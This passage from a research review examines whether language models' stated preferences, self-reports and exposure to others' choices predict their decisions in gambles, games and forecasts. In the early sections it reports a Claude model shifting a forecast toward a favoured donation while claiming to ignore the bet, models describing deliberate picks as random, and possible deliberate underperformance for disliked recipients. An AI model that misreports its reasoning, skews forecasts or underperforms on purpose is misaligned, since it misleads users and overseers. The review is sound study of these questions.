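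In this experiment, the models' stated preferences predicted their choices, but the models mostly described their picks as random. Summaries of their reasoning sometimes showed that a model had deliberately picked its favourite. A model can therefore report its preferences accurately but give a wrong explanation for its choice, so checking one doesn't show whether the other is accurate.

The same researchers found that preferences can also change forecasts. They asked models for their best estimate of the number of black spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate was above a threshold. In one example, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning summary started at 54 million and moved through 52.6, 48 and 41 million to 36 million. Claude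 repeatedly claimed to be ignoring the bet as the estimate fell. A Qwen model in the same situation openly aimed for the side of the threshold that helped the good cause.

An accurate estimate doesn't depend on who receives a donation, so in this case the model was partly choosing between causes when it should only have been predicting. This can also happen with more ordinary questions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which made the model, than when the investment was in OpenAI. The researchers say that many of the biases they found were small, and that they developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results can't be used to rank companies.

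In an experiment that Betley and colleagues call exploratory, models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with the results of the writing competitions. The difference may arise because completing a transfer sends the recipient the money, while a better essay only improves the chance that a judge picks it and a sponsor pays. Persisting with a transfer may also require only more attempts. However, the models might have been holding back for recipients they disliked, as they seemed to do for harmful projects, which wouldn't show that a preferred outcome makes them try harder.

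These experiments suggest that stated preferences predict what a model chooses better than they predict how well it performs. Choice matters more for a trading agent, because buying one share takes no more skill than buying another. But nearly all the evidence concerns broad likes and dislikes, and Yamin and colleagues' results show that the exact weights a model states can be badly wrong.

### From standard tests to social dilemmas

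Economists have standard tests of how much people care about others, equality and the environment. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) checked whether such tests predict how three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) play games in which these concerns conflict.

They gave the models a set of fifteen tests and three games:

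- In the public goods game, each player can keep tokens or contribute them, and contributions raise the players' total earnings but lower the contributor's own.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the common resource game, players who take too much from a shared stock can exhaust it.

Each model played against a program whose rule the prompt disclosed. The researchers then fitted a utility function to its decisions:

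U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE.

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and v measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The fit also allowed for random choices, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last action, so that a poor move wouldn't automatically be taken as a sign of an unusual preference.

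To illustrate a, suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner, so the player loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.9. If equality and the environment don't matter, contributing is worthwhile when 0.9a is more than 0.6(1 − a), that is, when a is above 0.4. A player with a = 0.5 contributes all its tokens, and a player with a = 0 keeps them.

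In the standard tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's money, so a, the weight on the partner's money, was about 0.5. In every game, a was close to zero. The models also showed less concern for the environment in the games than in the tests. In the final round of all three games, they earned more for themselves than predicted from their test results. Poor planning can't explain the difference, because the final round has no later rounds to plan for.

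In these tests, models make choices rather than describe their preferences, so the mismatch is between two sets of choices. It still casts doubt on a common way of measuring what models value. Perhaps the tests resemble well-known experiments on fairness, and the models give the fair answers that people often give. This would be consistent with Cook and colleagues' finding that models keep more money when the same decision appears as a currency exchange. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from wording.

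They also wrote instructions for 24 personas. Some told the model to care only about its own earnings, while others told it to divide its concern between equality and the environment. The fitted preferences broadly followed these instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. The exact weights were less reliable. Models instructed to care only about the environment had an average fitted weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common resource game. The lower weight may be partly because a selfish player also has reason not to exhaust the resource, which makes the two motives harder to tell apart.

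Play in one game was a better guide to play in another. The researchers used the preferences and decision habits they had fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in the others. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those for an ideal player that followed the persona's instructions perfectly, but they were slightly worse in a few cases, such as Qwen's play in the common resource game. Because the predictions also used habits like repeating the last action, part of their success may have nothing to do with what the models value. But the fitted preferences themselves agreed well across games, and for money and the environment they agreed better across games than with the test results.

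Someone deciding whether to trust an agent therefore learns more from watching it make similar decisions than from giving it a questionnaire. It isn't clear how similar the decisions have to be, because all three games had two players, a few rounds and the same kinds of payoff.

### Describing preferences that came from training

In the experiments above, nobody knew the model's true preferences in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a preference into the model and then asking about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and others trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money where the right answer was always the riskier option. The training examples never described this pattern. When the researchers later asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as inclined to take risks.

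The model could produce this result without examining itself. Under the persona account in an earlier section, training on risky choices would lead it to portray a bolder character, and a good text predictor should then also have that character call itself bold. The model's words and conduct would match because both come from the character, and they could match on broad traits without matching on exact numbers.

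A study by Plunkett and others, also from 2025, tested whether models could report the numerical weights behind their choices. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. A flat's natural light might matter twice as much as quiet surroundings. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't work them out from what people usually want. The training showed them only choices, but they could still report the weights with some accuracy. Further training on accurate reports made the models better at this, including for decisions that the researchers hadn't trained them to make.

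Reporting may have worked here, after failing for medical diagnoses, because the researchers had trained these models to follow one set of weights consistently. A model without such training may have no stable weights to report. Another possible reason is that the researchers asked which weights the model used, not which weights somebody should use. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both suggest that a developer who wants accurate reports should train for consistent choices first.

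Even an accurate report could come from general knowledge. If most models prefer safe investments, a model that says it prefers them will usually be right without any special knowledge of itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder and others, 2024) addressed this by training one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions and a second model to predict the first model's answers. The first model predicted itself better, even though the second had learned from examples of the first model's behaviour. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. It was much worse at predicting itself on more complex tasks, such as those involving longer answers.

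Critics doubt how far this extends. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked many open models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. A model may therefore describe its behaviour correctly only because it has learned how similar models behave. Such a description might be good enough for a user, but it would become unreliable if someone gave the model unusual preferences.

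Training on choices can thus change what a model says about itself, and training on accurate reports can improve later reports. But training a model to say something doesn't necessarily make it true. A developer who rewards an assistant for saying that it has no preferences, or that it weighs every dollar equally, trains only its statements. This may widen the gap between what the assistant says and what it chooses, unless the training also covers its choices or compares them with its statements.

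## Whether reading about other people's preferences changes a model's own choices

A crowded restaurant may be a better choice than the empty one next door, because the diners may know something about the food, but a crowd betting on heads in a coin toss is no reason to do the same. Psychologists call it informational influence when people treat others' choices as evidence about the world, and normative influence when they feel pressure to agree. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and points out that models don't feel embarrassment or seek approval as people do, so something else must explain why a model goes along with a crowd.

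An expected-utility chooser should follow other people's choices only where they are evidence about value. A text predictor could instead follow them because, if a passage says that most people prefer something, the next person in the passage probably prefers it too.

### Two currencies of equal value

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two older models that answer without a long reasoning phase. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that one Tenit exchanges for one Tana but that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas and so on. In half the runs, they swapped the names. The models then stated their own preferences between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chance, and a sure sum of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies.

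Since the currencies have the same value, the lottery always pays 10. A model that maximizes expected value should be indifferent between the lottery and a sure 10, and should turn down a sure 8 or 5. When the sure sum was 10, 37.5% of runs followed the reported preference: they took the sum when it was in the currency people liked, but not when it was in the other. When the sure sum was 5, 17.0% of runs still followed the preference, even though taking the sum halved the expected value.

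The 37.5% is compatible with expected utility theory, because the options tie and a chooser may break a tie in any way. The 17.0% is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the model treated a Tenit as worth t Tanas, the lottery would be worth 5t + 5 Tanas on average, and 5 Tenits would be worth 5t, which is less for every value of t. Risk aversion could explain the choice, but with square-root utility a Tenit would have to be worth nearly 6 Tanas, while the reported preferences require only about 1.09.

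In a second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make that choice, so it doesn't imply a preference for Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and the effect was again weaker when choosing Tenits cost more. GPT-4o inferred in all of its written answers that people liked Tenits better.

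The researchers conclude that the models copy behaviour without working out what it implies. But the prompt partly justifies the models' responses. It also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", and writers rarely mention that people prefer 12 of one thing to 11 of another they value equally. Human readers might have drawn the same conclusion as the models, but the study didn't test any.

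### Reports of loss aversion

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. To measure it, Yechiam and Tarabeih offered the models coin tosses in which one side won 6 dollars and the other lost between 2 and 7 dollars. They divided 6 by the largest loss a model accepted and by the smallest loss it refused, then averaged the two results to get a loss aversion coefficient. A coefficient of 2 would mean that losing a dollar counts about twice as much as winning one.

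| Largest loss accepted | Smallest loss refused | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | 1.75 |
| $4 | $5 | 1.35 |
| $5 | $6 | 1.10 |
| $6 | $7 | 0.93 |

An expected-value maximiser accepts a loss of 5, refuses a loss of 7 and is indifferent at 6, so it scores either 1.10 or 0.93.

Before offering the tosses, the researchers described an invented experiment in which people had faced the same tosses. In the first version, half the people accepted a possible loss of 3 dollars and most refused anything larger. In the second, most accepted losses up to 6 dollars. After the first, loss-averse version, GPT-4o's average coefficient was 1.26 when the experiment had 10,583 participants and 1.22 when it had 43. After the second, it was 1.07 for both sizes. Qwen's coefficient was 1.74 after the first version and about 0.93 after the second. The number of participants made no significant difference.

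Yechiam and Tarabeih call the people in the second version gain seeking, but the majority there accepted every toss that didn't lose money on average and refused the one that did, so a model could copy them and still maximise expected value. In the loss-averse version, copying the reported group meant giving up expected value. Qwen's score of 1.74 is almost exactly that of someone who stops at a loss of 3 dollars, as that group did. GPT-4o gave up less expected value, and its choices changed most for the toss with a 5-dollar loss, which is worth only 50 cents on average.

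In the last study, each model read the abstract of one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion, which reported average human coefficients of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. With no abstract, GPT-4o scored 1.09, about as close to maximising expected value as this measure can show. It scored 1.79 with the abstract that reported 1.96, even though that abstract described loss aversion as a bias, and 1.04 with the one that reported 1.07. Reading the full papers instead had a smaller effect, with scores of 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's score changed little, from 1.05 with the abstract that reported the lowest coefficient to 1.17 with the one that reported the highest.

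The researchers suggest that papers on human biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. But they had told the models to answer using only the information provided. When that information is an abstract about loss-averse people, a model could follow the instruction by answering as those people would. The runs without an abstract didn't include this instruction, so the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 combines the effects of the abstract and the instruction. The invented experiment is a better test of copying because its prompt had no such instruction, and GPT-4o's answers changed much less there.

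When GPT-4o answered the questions about all six tosses together instead of one at a time, the reports changed its choices only where the loss equalled the gain. Copying the reports in those cases does not lower expected value, so a model that chooses by expected value would behave this way. GPT-4o could evidently compare the tosses by expected value, but whether it did depended on the layout of the questions.

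### Newer models

No direct replication with reasoning models seems to have appeared. The closest study is *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played people with various musical tastes. Each agent picked four of 48 newly written songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could also see how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

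The counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. Models without a reasoning phase moved 2.4 times as far from their independent judgement as reasoning models did, and 3.2 times as far when the list put popular songs first. With that ordering, GPT-5 moved about as far as people had in a similar 2006 experiment with downloads, though the designs differ in many ways.

Some of this is reasonable, because the earlier agents had read the lyrics and their recommendations were evidence of quality. But chance early choices also had lasting effects. In all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. Popularity drifted back towards that independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups of people, but showed no consistent drift among the models.

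Reasoning models may do better on gambles, where they can calculate the answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of 360 people. The correlation with an expected-payoff maximiser was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people was low partly because the researchers had chosen problems on which people depart from expected value. Changing the order of the options or describing gains as losses hardly affected the reasoning models. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference between the two kinds of model. All the models became less like the maximiser when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, but conversational models changed much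 more.

A model with these habits would probably work out the coin tosses and ignore what other people chose, but the prompts in that study didn't mention anyone else's choices. Reasoning also helps less when there is nothing to calculate. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, and varied details of the purchase. Paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account made the premium version 36% more popular, although the buyer kept any unspent money either way. Calling the purchase a treat rather than an ordinary one had a far larger effect. Human shoppers respond in the same direction, but that doesn't mean the models reach their choices in the same way. The theory of human choice predicts that these details make buyers put less weight on price and more on quality, and the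 models shifted that way in only 26% of combinations of model and detail.

Thinking before answering didn't reduce these effects in four Qwen 3 models, and it increased them in two. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer the user's preferences from such details. An assistant shopping for someone else should do that, so not all of this sensitivity is a mistake.

Another difficulty in repeating the currency study on a recent model is that the model might recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that the leading models do so when told explicitly what a majority chose, because such reports closely resemble classic psychology experiments. When a round-table discussion replaced the reports, so that the model had to pick up other opinions from conversation, the odds that it changed its opinion were still 54% higher than in the comparison condition.

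### Assuming that people maximise expected value

Conversely, a model's idea of the best choice can make its predictions of other people's choices less accurate. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 pairs of gambles from a large collection of human decisions. They asked models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict one participant's choice, to predict the proportion of participants who would choose each gamble, and to say what "you" would choose.

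When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's individual choices had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always takes the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When GPT-4o chose for itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule. It gave nearly the same answers whether it was predicting or choosing, and those answers were better as choices than as predictions.

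Step-by-step reasoning caused most of this, as the figures for GPT-4 Turbo show:

| GPT-4 Turbo's predictions | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's choices | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Correlation with the expected-value rule | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Mean squared error against people's choices | 0.137 | 0.160 |

Reasoning brought the predictions slightly closer to the pattern of human choices but increased the error, likely because of overconfidence, since a model that reasons gives the same answer in every run. If 70% of people take A, a forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.01, but a model that answers B in every run forecasts 0% and has an error of 0.49. Without reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo gave answers that suggested it sometimes ignored the probabilities in the gambles. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its answers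 came closer to what people do.

Liu and colleagues suspect that editing removes mistakes from books and articles, so models learn from text in which people look more logical than they are. People also overestimate how logical others are. When GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with human inferences. A model may therefore be good at predicting how people explain each other's behaviour but bad at predicting the behaviour itself.

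In later studies, models' errors don't all go in the same direction. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini simulated the lottery choices of survey participants. Both were more cautious than the participants, though o1-mini came closer to their choices. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the direction of 30 effects from classic social experiments, and then to act as the participants. The best model scored 0.847 for prediction but 0.453 for reproducing the effects.

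Zheng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose a change in the rules raises the share of people who think cooperating benefits them from a quarter to three quarters, and people cooperate only if they think this. A model may hold the same beliefs but always cooperate, because post-training rewarded kindness. It can then correctly predict that people will cooperate more, even though its own cooperation doesn't increase. None of these researchers repeated Liu and colleagues' gambles, so it is unknown whether the newest reasoning models still predict that people will maximise expected value.

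### Models trained on human choices

Training a model on people's real decisions should correct its forecasts, but might also change its own choices. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They used ordinary log loss, computed only on the participants' responses and not on the rest of the text.

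Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 on participants who were not in its training data, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama, so it typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64% instead of 56%. It also did better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment.

The researchers then had Centaur play some of the experiments itself, feeding its own responses back into the prompt. In a task with two slot machines, it won about as much as people do and explored the less familiar machine about as often. Its behaviour moved closer to people's on ten measures from psychological tasks, while its scores on ordinary performance tests stayed stable. Training a model to predict people therefore seems to change its own choices without destroying its other skills. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which training on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly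 changed a model's stated preferences.

Centaur was trained only on participants' responses, so even when it appears to play for itself, it may be predicting what a participant would do. Binz and colleagues don't report asking it both to choose for itself and to predict people's choices on the same problems.

Even if a model chose an option as often as people do, that wouldn't show it had learned why they choose it. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave two small models and 110 people repeated choices with feedback. Both groups acted as if rare outcomes mattered less than they should. The models did this mostly because they reacted to the last round, while people's choices depended on a longer history.

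### Asking one model to predict, calculate and choose

The missing experiment would ask one model three questions about the same gambles, in separate conversations: what share of people take each option, what each option is worth on average, and which option the model takes. Liu and colleagues asked for forecasts and choices but not for each option's average value, and they didn't vary what the model read about other people.

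The experimenters would write several hundred new pairs of gambles, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and have people choose from each pair before testing the models. In half the pairs, most people should choose the option with the lower expected value, so that correctly predicting people's choices and correctly calculating expected value lead to different answers. Asking a model each choice question a hundred times would measure its choice probability to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error).

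A prompt's wording has to make clear whether the model should make its own choice or predict one. A prompt in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) contains an instruction to choose an option in the style of some examples, followed by an instruction to "predict the choice for the next question", so the answer could be either a choice or a prediction.

The experimenters would then repeat all three questions with a report of what other people chose, setting the percentages at random. The calculation shouldn't change. The forecast should change if the report concerns similar people. The choice should change only when the report bears on value, for instance when one prize is in a sealed box and the people in the report have looked inside. This comparison would show whether the model is learning from other people or copying them.

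One equation can summarise the choices:

ln(odds of B) = k × (expected value of B − expected value of A) + c × ln(reported odds of B).

Here k measures how much the model responds to value and c how much it responds to the report. In the running example, B is worth 10 dollars more than A:

| Kind of model | k | c | Takes B after "70% chose A" | Takes B after "70% chose B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value chooser | Very large | 0 | 100% | 100% |
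| Predictor that continues the report | 0 | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Reward formula with β = 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 54% | 86% |

If prediction and choice are different tasks, a model should resemble one of the top two rows, depending on which task it is doing, and improving its forecasts shouldn't improve its choices. If they are the same calculation, the report acts as the reference policy, c should be close to 1, and a single β should fit every gamble.

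The results for the two currencies look most like what the formula predicts, because the models followed people's preferences less as doing so cost more. With a reference that favours the popular currency by 69 to 31 and β = 2.5 units of currency, the formula gives gaps of 37.5 and 17 percentage points. This proves little, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two results like these. But with the same numbers, the formula also predicts a gap of about 33 points for the sure 8, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

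Supporters of the two-level view would expect k and c to change with the character. They would predict that a model ignores the crowd when playing an actuary and follows it when playing a nervous first-time investor, while its calculations stay the same. The character descriptions would have to be vivid, because a one-sentence role may have little effect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), telling twelve models to act as rational investors raised rational answers by only 4.3% on questions about preferences.

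The experimenters should also copy the model's own calculated values into some of the choice prompts. If its choices then change, it wasn't using those values before. *More Than Just Style* (2026) suggests that small models often don't use such values. In its experiment, Llama 3.1 8B changed 82.5% of its choices under one personality type and 50% under another when the expected payoffs were added to otherwise identical gambles.

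Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur would make a useful pair to test, because Centaur is the same model with 0.15% more parameters. Centaur should predict people better. If it calculates as well as Llama but its choices are closer to the majority's, even when the question is plainly about its own choice, then learning to predict people has changed what the model chooses. If its choices are the same as Llama's, a model can learn to predict people without starting to choose as they do.
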